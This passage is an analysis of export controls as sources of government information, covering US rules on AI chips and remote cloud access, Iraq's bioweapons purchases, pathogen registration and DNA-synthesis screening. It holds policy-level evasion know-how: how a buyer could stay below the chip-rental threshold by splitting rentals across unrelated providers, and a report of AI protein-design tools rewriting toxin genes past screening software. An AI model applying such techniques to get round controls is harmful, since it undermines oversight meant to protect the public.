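BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of success. It therefore expected to receive more information by relaxing a ban. BIS estimated that the extra paperwork would total 28.3 hours a year, or 17 minutes per application, which is less than it allows for an ordinary application with none of these attachments. Gathering the supply data and customer lists must take far longer.

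Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for its data centre in Singapore, BIS still presumes refusal. Applicants therefore disclose the most about chips going to China, while Chinese companies have had good reason to look for computing power elsewhere without applying for a licence.

### Why renting a chip left no record

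They could do so lawfully. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The reasoning is that a cloud customer sends data and gets back results without receiving a controlled item. BIS took a similar view of software that foreigners could run on an American server but not download.

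This was sensible for ordinary business computing and spared thousands of companies from seeking permission to run a payroll system. But it also meant that a Chinese AI laboratory that couldn't buy H100s could rent thousands of them in Malaysia. The data centre did not have to tell BIS about its customer, and if the seller of the chips had filed anything, the filing would have listed the data centre as the end user.

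BIS closed much of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, or companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Press summaries, such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describe the rule as treating remote access as an export, but it controls access less directly, by regulating what happens to the chips. Wiley therefore concludes that the 2009 opinion survives in a much narrower form.

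BIS's regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to ask. BIS also expects chip exporters, foundries and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, though most of what they find will stay in company files.

The control also applies after delivery. If a data centre that has served only local firms starts renting a large block of chips to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if the chips don't move. Morrison Foerster adds that this requirement holds whether or not the operator took part in the original sale. Servers built abroad are covered too, because the usual exclusion for products with little American content doesn't apply.

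### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

A "significant" volume of computing power is a total above 12,000,000 TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so a customer can rent up to 758 of them without triggering the rule. Data centres usually install these chips in servers of eight, which makes the practical limit 94 servers, or 752 chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have a TPP of about 40,000, so about 300 of them reach the threshold, and four of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks stay below it.

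This is still a lot of computing. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, whose combined TPP is nearly three times the threshold, and that the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A cluster of 758 H800s, which falls below the threshold, could supply that in about five months. TPP measures only how fast the chips work. A customer who rents 750 H100s for a year gets more than five times as much computing as one who rents 1,500 for a month, yet only the shorter rental needs a licence. Leading models now take far more computing to train than V3 did, so the threshold is a greater obstacle to their developers than this example implies.

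Suppose an operator in the Malaysian state of Johor owns 4,000 H100s and rents 700 to a company in Shenzhen. It needs no licence for the rental. If the customer asks for 100 more, the total rises to about 12.7 million TPP and the operator has to apply. Putting the extra 100 chips in a second building across town would not avoid this if the two sites are linked, because BIS adds together "linked data centres", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without that provision, an operator could split any contract into blocks of 750 chips, with little effect on customers who only want to run finished models.

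The customer could still rent 700 chips from each of four unrelated companies. Their sites would not be linked in BIS's sense, so none of the four would have to apply, and none would know about the others.

A rule-writer should also be clearer than BIS about whose use counts toward the limit. BIS's summary refers to computing supplied to "companies" based in the listed countries, but its description of the control refers to "an entity". Morrison Foerster follows the first wording and Wiley the second. If the limit applies to each customer, ten unrelated Chinese start-ups could each rent 700 chips in the same building without a filing. If it applies to all customers together, renting to the second start-up would require a licence.

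The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these a lesser threat. But large Chinese internet companies run recommender systems and also train general AI models, often on the same kind of chip. To rely on the exemption, a data centre has to know which its customer is doing, and a company that rents out whole machines may be unable to tell.

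Data centres that already served large Chinese customers and want to continue must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". If they all apply, BIS will receive a near-complete list of big Chinese rentals abroad. The list will leave out operators who end their contracts, and probably some who are afraid to apply. Morrison Foerster says BIS has made significant but contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind, and a company that thinks it may have broken the rules has good reason to hesitate before describing its conduct on a government form. BIS could have avoided this problem by promising not to penalise companies for what they disclosed by the deadline.

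### Five countries, and an exemption for American companies

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Before the rule, a Malaysian company could buy thousands of H100s without anyone applying for a licence, unless the seller knew that the buyer or its parent was Chinese. US customs data was not much help in tracing these sales either, because many of the chips never pass through the United States on their way from Taiwanese factories.

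BIS should now receive either a licence application or a report for every lawful shipment to the five countries. Companies with their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States may still receive chips in those countries without a licence if the seller reports the sale. So Microsoft can build a data centre in Johor if its suppliers file reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence.

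It is less clear what the reports must contain. In the rule's summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentions only "certain reporting requirements". It publishes the instructions on its website, where it warns that they may change. BIS can therefore add a question in a day, which is useful when smugglers change their methods. But companies can't be sure what records they will need to keep, and one year's count of reports may not be comparable with the next year's. The duty to report also falls on the exporter or whoever passes the chips on, who may know little about the site.

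A report would need to give at least the buyer and its parent, the address of the data centre, the model and number of chips, and the names of any large remote customers to replace a licence application for this purpose. A seller knows most of this on the day of the sale, but remote customers may arrive later, and only the data centre will know who they are. The exemption does not free American companies from the rule on Chinese customers, so one that rents out 800 H100s in Johor to a Shenzhen firm still needs a licence.

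The same 800 chips would not need a licence in Virginia. The control applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not cover the sale of a chip to an American data centre. BIS describes it as a restriction on overseas data centres. The United States has more AI chips than any other country, so leaving out domestic sales would be odd if the only aim were to learn who uses large amounts of computing.

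### Subsidiaries abroad

Another gap let Chinese companies buy chips outright through subsidiaries in other countries. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply such subsidiaries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) recounts. In January 2025 BIS moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to a different section of its regulations as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing advanced chips worldwide. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements.

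Exporters were unsure whether the subsidiary requirement had also lapsed. On 31 May 2026 BIS said it had not, because the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a lawyers' summary of the guidance.

Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, and that officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed. Eighteen months seems too long, since the doubt lasted just over a year from the May 2025 announcement and about sixteen and a half months from the January rewrite. BIS has the better legal argument, because moving a requirement to another section doesn't repeal it. But exporters had some reason to be confused, and the agency took a year to settle the question.

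Whichever side was right, BIS has no record of sales by exporters who honestly believed they needed no licence, because they did not apply for one. The confusion affected only the most powerful chips, because the licence requirement for weaker ones had stayed in place. BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using their existing chips until further notice. It could have filled the gap in its records, without punishing anyone, by asking sellers to list their sales to Chinese subsidiaries during the disputed period.

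### What each kind of filing reveals

*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, would have given the government a much wider view of who uses advanced chips by extending licensing to almost the whole world. BIS issued it in the last days of the Biden administration. Close allies would have been largely exempt. Most other countries would each have had a quota worth about 50,000 H100s until 2027, and a buyer could have had up to 1,700 H100s a year outside the quota. The Trump administration dropped the plan after protests from industry and allied governments, and BIS never enforced it. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it, including a control on the weights of certain AI models. As a result, a company that builds a large AI data centre in India today will usually leave no licensing record.

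The Diffusion Rule relied heavily on pre-approval of data centres, a scheme that BIS had opened in 2024. An operator applied once, described its ownership, customers and security, and agreed to inspections and regular reporting. Suppliers could then ship chips to it without a licence for each order.

BIS also has two licence exceptions for less powerful chips. An exporter who uses Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) to send them to China has to notify BIS first. The notification gives the chip's TPP, the parties, the volume and the value, and BIS has 25 days to review it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip FAQs Tackle Advanced Computing Notification, US Persons Controls* (2024). Exporters shouldn't expect routine approval, according to a law firm briefing on JD Supra, because BIS can still require a licence if it sees a security concern. Under the other exception, Advanced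 Computing Authorized (ACA), exporters can send the same kinds of chip to some other countries of concern without notifying anyone, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) explains.

| Route | Who files, and when | What the government learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | Exporter, before the sale | Item, parties, quantity, value and end use, plus remote users for chips going to China | Describes one moment; later customers appear only if a condition requires it |
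| Pre-approved data centre | Operator, once, then periodic reports | Ownership, security and customers of a whole site, whoever supplied the chips | Few operators will qualify or accept inspections |
| Notified exception (NAC) | Exporter, before shipment | TPP, parties, volume and value | Little about use after delivery |
| Exception without notice (ACA) | Nobody | Nothing, unless an investigator asks for records | No routine visibility |
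| Exemption for US-based companies in the five countries | Exporter | Whatever BIS's current instructions require | Depends on how well the seller knows the site |

A licence application gives the fullest account of a deal. Pre-approval is better for following computing power over time, since only the operator knows who is using the chips at any given time. NAC is a reasonable compromise for weaker chips, much like the 30-day review of encryption products. ACA is the hardest to defend as a way of gathering information. A seller who ships a mid-range chip directly to China has to notify BIS, but one who ships it to a neighbouring country does not, even though the chip can then be sent on illegally to China. Requiring a short notification under ACA would add little work for exporters.

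The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also require reports after delivery, as its regulations already do for exports of certain high-performance computers to a list of higher-risk countries. A similar report on AI chips, filed some months after installation and giving the site and its largest customers, would cover the period that licence applications miss.

### Industry's objections and BIS's case

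Much of the argument is about money. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled in roughly the first two weeks of the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The figure combines lost contracts with contracts that may resume once BIS grants a licence, so it probably overstates the lasting loss. Singapore's government is studying the effects, and Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warned that the crackdown could end South-east Asia's data-centre boom. Delays also cost money, and American chip companies were already complaining about slow licences for sales to close allies.

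Feasibility may be a stronger objection. A data centre has to trace each large customer to its ultimate parent, through holding companies in places that don't publish ownership records. It may soon have to run a different test on the same customer, because BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule, which covers firms at least half owned by listed parties, could take effect in January. *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains that control without ownership doesn't count under that rule, but that exporters must investigate a shared board member or a large minority stake as a warning sign. A Chinese-run company with dispersed shareholders and an office in Singapore could pass one test and fail the other.

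Operators also have to decide whether their sites are "linked". Morrison Foerster suggests that they consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and that companies use the comment period to challenge both the threshold and the way BIS adds sites together. The law lets BIS put export rules into effect before the public has commented. The January rule had no comment period, and companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the November rule, which already applies. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on FDP IFR* (2025) urged the Commerce Department to revive an advisory committee on export administration so that engineers could contribute earlier. This modest request would also serve the government, since outside engineers might have caught mistakes like the 2022 link-speed test, which Nvidia got round with the H800.

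BIS argues that the November rule is a "logical extension" of what it already did. It makes little sense to stop a Chinese company from buying 5,000 chips and then let it rent the same 5,000 in a neighbouring country. BIS says a company with that much computing power could train models that help to develop weapons or carry out cyber-espionage. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says the change brings remote access into line with the controls on shipments, and credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with drafting the rule. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as the end of a loophole that China had used for years.

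The argument is convincing as a case for the restriction. It is weaker as a case for visibility, which BIS barely addresses beyond its remark about oversight of chip designers. The rule gives the government its first routine view of large Chinese rentals abroad, but only from operators who still want that business despite the threat of penalties. BIS has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and tighter controls. A host government may respond by policing its data centres, or by becoming less willing to tell American officials what it finds.

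SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models in China and to use overseas data centres mainly for running them, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Training there on chips from Chinese foundries would generate no American filings. If the forecast is right, the American government will know more about who is using American chips but less about who is training the largest Chinese models.

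## Choosing controls where most uses are harmless: biological materials and equipment

The chip rules depend on counting. If officials know that a company has bought 5,000 H100s, they know roughly how much computing it can do, because it can't make more chips itself. Counting works badly in biology because a laboratory with one vial of anthrax bacteria can grow as much as its tanks and nutrients allow. A licence for two vials also looks the same whether the buyer wants to test a vaccine or fill a bomb. Iraq bought most of its cultures two or three vials at a time. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) reports that, by Iraq's own later figure, one site made 8,425 litres of anthrax in 1990.

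The equipment also has ordinary uses. A fermenter is a tank that keeps microbes warm, stirred and fed, and the same models make vaccines, yeast and animal feed. By October 1995 the UN inspectors monitoring Iraq's biological industry had to cover 79 sites, though they knew of only five with a significant role in weapons work. The 79 included 35 research and university sites, 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, and eight diagnostic laboratories.

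Much of the rest is skill, and no export licence would have recorded what the people in Iraq's programme knew. The programme had about ten staff at the end of 1985, and eight people ran its first production plant. Rehab Taha, the microbiologist who led the work, had taken her doctorate in Britain. At least five researchers from an earlier institute, which Iraq dissolved in 1979 after it had achieved little, also contributed later, according to UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a history of the programme by the UN inspectors.

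### What exporters file

The Australia Group's members try to list only the items that matter most to a weapons maker. Their biological lists cover dangerous human, animal and plant pathogens, toxins, and equipment such as fermenters, centrifuges and dryers. They set limits by size or performance. A fermenter is listed if it holds 20 litres or more, and a spray dryer if, among other things, it can make particles of 10 micrometres or less, which are small enough to lodge in the lungs. Members also tell one another when they refuse a licence, so a buyer refused in one country can't easily try another without officials there knowing.

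An American exporter of a listed culture fills in the same form Corbel used for its gauges, but many sales need no form. US companies can generally ship listed equipment to other members without a licence, and in December 2023 BIS extended this to certain pathogens and toxins. Vaccines have a separate entry with much lighter controls.

A company may also need a deemed-export licence before it teaches a foreign employee how to produce a listed pathogen. Most university work is exempt as open research, so officials learn about some company staff and restricted projects but very little about who is training in microbiology.

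### Cultures bought under licence

Iraq is a useful test here because inspectors later learned what the buyers had been doing. The Senate Banking Committee's *United States Dual-Use Exports to Iraq* (1994) reconstructs the American side of the trade. The committee's staff asked the Commerce Department about exports of biological materials, then went to a principal supplier, the American Type Culture Collection in Maryland, which keeps standard strains for laboratories. It had records from 1985 onward. According to the committee, the Commerce Department had licensed the exports.

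| Date | Recipient | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| February 1985 | Atomic Energy Agency | A fungus that causes smut in cereals |
| February and July 1985 | Ministry of Higher Education; a regional office | A fungus related to one that causes lung disease |
| 2 May 1986 | Ministry of Higher Education | 24 cultures, including three strains of anthrax, six of botulinum and four of *Brucella* |
| August 1987 | State Company for Drug Industries | Eight cultures, mostly common test strains |
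| August 1987 to January 1989 | Atomic Energy Commission | *E. coli* and cloned genetic material |
| 29 September 1988 | Ministry of Trade | 11 cultures, including four strains of anthrax and one of botulinum |

UN inspectors told the committee they had found evidence of Iraqi weapons research on seven species of bacteria, all of which are in the May 1986 order. UNMOVIC confirms that the University of Baghdad ordered strains through the ministry on behalf of Taha's group, which was then working at Iraq's main chemical weapons plant. So the supplier's list correctly named the organisms and a real ministry, but the end user was Taha's group.

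The 1988 order may have followed a similar route. In January 1986, an Iraqi directive made an import office in the Ministry of Trade the "civilian cover" for the Technical Research Centre, which took over the weapons programme in 1987. This link is an inference, because the supplier's list does not show which office received the cultures.

The Senate's reconstruction also has weaknesses. The committee wrote that none of the cultures had been weakened, but its list marks the tularaemia strain as avirulent, meaning unable to cause disease. The Americans did not supply everything. Two more anthrax strains reached the weapons group in December 1985, when the American supplier recorded no shipment. Iraq also took gas gangrene bacteria from one of its military hospitals, a transfer no exporting country could have known about. The published lists also don't include the purposes applicants gave.

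An official who saw only the 1986 application might reasonably have approved it. Iraq had a state company that made livestock vaccines, including one for anthrax, and brucellosis was common there. Iraq's war with Iran and its use of chemical weapons were grounds for suspicion, but they were not part of the application.

The people who knew most about Iraq's weapons were not reading the licences. In the Department of Defense's *Questions from Chairman Riegle* (1994), a set of answers to the committee's chairman, the department said that Commerce had asked it to review only 16 dual-use cases between 1980 and 1994. Two reached the Defense Intelligence Agency. They concerned computers and signal-processing equipment, and the agency recommended refusing both. Its specialists in biological weapons knew of some of Iraq's purchases but generally did not know which American companies were the suppliers.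 The department added that intelligence agencies could not monitor American companies, so they depended on Commerce to tell them. (The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* found that Commerce had also failed to refer missile and nuclear cases to the State and Energy departments.)

In a 1994 newspaper report, which the Cambridge Clarion reproduces, a spokesman defending the supplier confirmed the exports and said that Commerce had requested them after Iraqi officials approached the department. The same report says the exports stopped in February 1989, when stricter rules came in.

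### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Ordinary sales records did the most to break Iraq's denials. Bacteria grow on a nutrient mixture called growth medium, which hospitals use in small amounts to identify infections. Until mid-1995 Iraq maintained that ten people had done some defensive research and written ten papers. In April of that year the United Nations (1995) published the inspectors' comparison of that account with Iraq's imports.

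- Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of medium in 1988. Its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so this was almost two centuries' supply of a product that keeps for four or five years.
- The medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Diagnostic laboratories normally buy packages of a kilogram or less, because an opened package spoils quickly.
- The types suited anthrax and botulinum, and did not include those that hospitals use most.
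- The inspectors could find only 22 tonnes.

Iraq said the order had been a one-off mistake by the Ministry of Health's supplier, and that rioters had destroyed the missing 17 tonnes in provincial hospitals after the Gulf War. But the ministry had kept buying small quantities of medium through its own import division. In one case it bought a few kilograms of two types only months after the import office had bought more than two tonnes of the same types. Iraq later admitted that it had "recreated" the documents it produced to prove that the hospitals had received the shipment.

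The inspectors had to ask for the sales records. According to JTA, a news agency relaying a report in the Times, they wrote to a handful of governments in December 1994, and Israel supplied documents showing that Oxoid, a British company, had sold Iraq ten tons. That would be about a quarter of the total. When asked in Parliament which Western companies had supplied Iraq, a British minister replied that the government did not comment in detail on what inspectors told it about companies (Hansard, 1995).

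Nobody outside the trade seems to have connected these sales until six years after they took place. At least two members of the Security Council were pressing in March 1995 for an end to sanctions on Iraq, but evidence of the sales persuaded them that Iraq was hiding a major programme, according to *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, a 1996 account. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents for offensive use.

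The sales records were only partly responsible for Iraq's disclosures. Since May, Iraq had been offering to discuss biology if the inspectors closed their other files, hoping for relief from sanctions. It also continued to deny that it had put any agent into weapons. The inspectors strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its new production figures to account for the missing medium, whose quantity they had published in April. Iraq abandoned this version on 17 August, ten days after Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the programme, defected to Jordan. It then admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. Sales records could show that Iraq had bought far too much medium, but the defection was needed to reveal what Iraq had done with it.

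### The fermenter that never arrived

Licensing worked better on the equipment. In 1988 Iraq ordered a 5,000-litre fermenter for its new production site, Al Hakam, from a European company. The company cancelled the contract at the end of 1989 because its government would not grant an export licence. Iraq tried to hide the destination of at least one fermenter for the site by giving a different location and organisation on the end-user certificate, the buyer's signed statement of where goods will go.

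The refusal limited the programme but did not stop it. Iraq had already moved nine vessels of about 1,500 to 1,850 litres to Al Hakam in November 1988 from a veterinary vaccine laboratory, which had installed them in 1983. It also took over a smaller fermenter from a plant that had tried to make animal feed. Iraq originally bought the vaccine line to make vaccines, so even an accurate licence application in 1983 would have given no warning. Tracking the vessels would have required mandatory reports whenever they were moved.

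In October 1988 the import office and a firm called the Arabian Trading Company both asked for bids on a 5,000-litre plant under the same reference number, 5/83/6072, a clue that a careful supplier might have noticed. Iraq later denied knowing anything about the firm.

| What Iraq sought | Type of record | Who read it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| American cultures, 1985–89 | Export licences and the supplier's shipping records | Commerce before shipment; Senate staff in 1994 |
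| Growth medium, 1988 | Ordinary sales records | UN inspectors, from December 1994 |
| 5,000-litre fermenter, 1988–89 | Application for an export licence | Licensing officials, in time to refuse it |
| Virulent anthrax strains | An order that the supplier later confirmed | UN inspectors, by April 1995 |
| Vaccine fermenters, moved in 1988 | Papers from a genuine purchase in 1983 | Inspectors, after the war |

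### Registering pathogens and screening DNA

An export licence covers only what crosses a border, and in 1995 the United States learned how little it knew about cultures held at home. An Ohio man ordered plague bacteria by post from the same American Type Culture Collection, using the letterhead of a laboratory that didn't exist, and received three vials. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud.

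Congress responded in 1996 with a law controlling transfers of listed pathogens and toxins, and in 2002 it extended registration to anyone who holds them. The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Agriculture Department, now oversees somewhat more than 200 organisations. Each must tell the government which agents it keeps, which rooms they are in, and who has access to them. The FBI screens those people, and officials must approve each transfer beforehand. Hospital laboratories that find a listed organism in a patient's sample need not register if they report it and promptly destroy or transfer it.

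This register is a much better guide to who can work with anthrax than a file of export licences, because it is kept up to date and covers people as well as materials. However, it does not cover foreign laboratories, and a change to the list can end its coverage of a whole field. A revision that took effect in January 2025 dropped three species of *Brucella*, including the two that Iraq had ordered. This spared diagnostic laboratories a good deal of paperwork, but it also ended the programme's record of who keeps those species.

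Registering or licensing cultures doesn't deal well with customers who order genes. Companies make DNA to sequences that customers send them, and in 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had used mail-order DNA to rebuild horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. Many suppliers compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have done this voluntarily since 2009. If an order looks suspicious, the company asks the customer to explain it and may refuse the order or call the FBI. The government therefore learns about a few alarming orders, and the companies keep the records of the rest.

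American rules on screening have been unsettled since 2025. A 2024 White House framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened. In May 2025 an executive order directed officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but no new version had appeared by the end of the year. The government's July 2025 AI plan called for a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, which would help them detect a buyer who splits an order among several companies. A Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require screening. The European Commission proposed its own requirements in December 2025.

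Screening also has technical gaps. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in 2025 that AI protein-design tools could rewrite the genes for known toxins so that some screening software missed them. The software's makers issued updates that caught most of the rewritten genes, but not all. A laboratory that prints its own DNA may also have no outside supplier to check the sequences it makes.

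### A short list or a long one

Growth medium gave the UN inspectors some of their best evidence, but requiring a licence for it would bring in orders from hospitals all over the world. A short list that leaves out such items lets officials concentrate on a few sales that matter, instead of receiving more applications than they can read.

Suppose a long list produces 100,000 filings a year, of which five come from weapons programmes. If reviewers catch four of the five and wrongly flag 1% of the innocent filings, they will have about 1,000 false alarms, or 250 for every real case they catch. Now suppose a short list produces 1,000 filings, two of them from weapons programmes. If reviewers catch both and wrongly flag 1% of the rest, they will have about ten false alarms. They can investigate all twelve cases properly, but they never hear of the other three programmes.

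Reviewers working from the short list can also misinterpret the exports they do see. Someone who looked only at licences would have thought that Iraq was collecting cultures, because the drums of growth medium, the cheapest and most suspicious evidence, did not need a licence. The long list would have put the drums in the licensing records, though reviewers might not have read the entries.

The United States took a middle course in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule, *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), that added two kinds of advanced instrument to the control lists. The first is flow cytometers, which measure several properties of cells one at a time, if they have at least 26 detectors or channels or are specially designed for spectral analysis. The second is a type of mass spectrometer specially designed to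 study whole proteins. BIS was mainly concerned about the data, arguing that countries of concern could use large, high-quality biological datasets to train AI systems for work on human performance, brain-machine interfaces and possibly biological weapons. BIS's press release, *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025), described the controls as "targeted".

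Until then, BIS had listed these instruments in the same entry as many other kinds of laboratory equipment and required a licence for very few destinations. One of BIS's stated reasons for the new entry was "more transparency in trade flows". How much officials learn depends on the buyer and on how the maker sells the machine.

An American company that wants to sell a cytometer with 30 detectors to a Chinese university needs a licence, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of refusal. The company can use a licence exception to sell the same machine to a research institute in Saudi Arabia, but it must file an electronic export record with the customs system, giving the recipient and the new control-list entry. An instrument this expensive would usually need such a record anyway, but the new entry lets an analyst pick out these machines from thousands of others. The entry doesn't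 apply if the maker has cleared the same model with the Food and Drug Administration as a medical device and listed it there.

The rule covers know-how for designing and making the instruments, but not for operating them, so a foreign doctoral student can spend years using one in an American laboratory without anyone filing anything under the rule. BIS expected about 1,170 more licences a year, roughly 4% of the applications it processed in 2025. The actual number could well be lower, because the presumption of refusal will discourage applications for China.

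The medical exclusion is sensible. It keeps hospitals out of the system and loses little information, since a machine built for routine diagnosis is seldom the best one for collecting research data. Sales by other producing countries leave a bigger gap. Sony, for example, sells spectral cytometers from Japan, and the US government may have no record when a Chinese laboratory buys one. BIS would learn more if the main producing countries adopted the same entry and exchanged totals, even if some were unwilling to refuse any sales.

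A government can also apply a long control list to just one destination. From 1996 the UN required exporting countries to notify it of a wide range of dual-use goods bound for Iraq. The number of filings stayed manageable because they covered only one country's trade. This approach requires countries to have already agreed on which destination to watch, and in Iraq's case they agreed only after the Gulf War.

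### What researchers object to

Iraq's behaviour is evidence that export controls on pathogens can be useful, although many biologists call them futile because the organisms live in soil, livestock and hospital patients. Iraq had anthrax at home, yet it imported strains from abroad and, according to a potential supplier, tried to order specific virulent strains well suited to weapons. Iraq denied placing the order. Well-characterised strains with a known history save a weapons programme time, and an order for one gives officials a reason to ask questions. The biologists' objection is stronger when officials treat an absence of applications as good news, because a programme that uses local strains never has to apply.

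Cost is a stronger objection. A 2010 study by Dias and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* compared American research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2002 law. The number of papers had not fallen, but each paper cost two to five times as much in research money. Some of the extra cost came from security unrelated to reporting, so a register alone should cost less. But a small laboratory may still decide that a culture isn't worth the paperwork and destroy it, which deprives science of useful material and makes the field look more orderly in the register than it is.

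Researchers also dislike licences that depend on a colleague's citizenship. The deemed-export rule treats two people at the same bench differently because of their passports, which give little evidence of what either intends to do. Its defenders reply that knowledge can't be recalled once someone has taken it home, and that the exemption for publishable research means the rule doesn't affect most academics. But the rule is a poor source of information. The government learns more from registration, which covers everyone with access, including citizens, and links each person to the agents they can handle.

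Some of these objections lose force if a rule covers unusual quantities instead of ordinary items. A seller of growth medium could report only bulk sales, say a tonne or more a year to one customer, with the pack size and delivery address. It would never have to report a hospital that buys a few kilograms. Vaccine makers and large food companies would appear in the reports every year and soon become familiar. A buyer could stay below the limit by using several sellers, as Iraq may have done with its 39 tonnes, so the reports would have to go to one office that adds them up.

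## Combining filings into a picture of who is building what

A single export licence application describes one proposed deal. To learn who is acquiring a technology, and how much of it they have, analysts have to combine tens of thousands of applications a year with other records, including millions of customs declarations. Each step can introduce errors. For example, an office adding up bulk sales of growth medium would first have to decide whether "Gulf Dairy Supplies" and "Gulf Dairy Supply Co." were the same customer.

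### A licence for 4,000 accelerators

Suppose BIS licenses an American server maker to send 4,000 AI accelerators, each with the computing power of an Nvidia H100, to Serra Azul Computação S.A., an invented data-centre company in Campinas, Brazil. Over the next eight months, customs declarations record 2,500 of them leaving for Campinas. Serra Azul's sister company, SAC Nuvem Ltda., then applies to BIS to bring in 1,500 of the same accelerators from a distributor in Singapore. It applies in its own name because it would be the re-exporter.

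In the customs declarations, freight agents have typed "SERRA AZUL COMPUTACAO SA", "Serra Azul Comp." and, in one case, an English translation. The analyst first removes accents, punctuation and legal endings such as S.A., then compares addresses and tax numbers to decide which entries belong together. If the analyst merges two unrelated companies, the records will show a large buyer that doesn't exist. Failing to merge two spellings of one company's name can hide a real one. According to the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, Iraq's missile programme bought American machine tools in the 1980s through a company that used at least two English names, the Nesser Establishment for Mechanical Industries and the Nassr State Enterprise for Mechanical Industries, so a search for one exact name would have missed the other.

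Matching applications to shipments is easier, because American exporters enter the licence number in their customs declarations. Exporters who use NAC, the exception for weaker chips that requires notifying BIS, enter BIS's confirmation number in the same box, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. Exporters who use ACA, which requires no notice, have no such number to enter. SAC Nuvem's accelerators will travel from Singapore to Brazil without any American customs declaration.

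In a year when BIS processed 41,446 applications, companies exported $7.4 billion of goods under licences and $15.2 billion under licence exceptions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. An analyst who read only the licence files would have missed about two thirds of that trade by value.

The next step is to compare what officials authorised with what exporters shipped. The licence allows up to 4,000 accelerators, and the declarations account for 2,500. The other 1,500 may follow later, since American licences normally last four years. Serra Azul may have cut its order. The server maker may have shipped some units straight from a factory in Taiwan, or a clerk may have mistyped a licence number. Declared shipments often fall short of the licensed amount, usually for innocent reasons. If the declarations totalled 4,500, the exporter would have either broken the law or made a paperwork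 mistake.

The analyst checks the Brazilian company register for the buyer's owner and finds that one holding company owns most of both Serra Azul and SAC Nuvem. Officials can now treat the two applications as involving the same buyer and estimate how much computing power that buyer could have.

| Assumption | Accelerators | Total TPP | Time to repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run |
|---|---|---|---|
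| Only the recorded shipments arrive | 2,500 | 39.6 million | 47 days |
| The first licence is used in full, or the second order replaces the missing 1,500 | 4,000 | 63.3 million | 29 days |
| The buyer receives everything in both applications | 5,500 | 87.0 million | 21 days |

The last column uses the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and assumes the accelerators do nothing else. The highest count is more than twice the lowest, but this barely changes the assessment. With any of the three, the buyer could train a model like V3 within seven weeks but would need other chips to train a leading model.

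Electricity supply is a second way to check how many accelerators a site can run. An accelerator of this kind needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. If the Campinas site has a 4-megawatt connection, it can run 2,500 accelerators but not 4,000. Either the group is expanding, or it plans to put some of the accelerators elsewhere.

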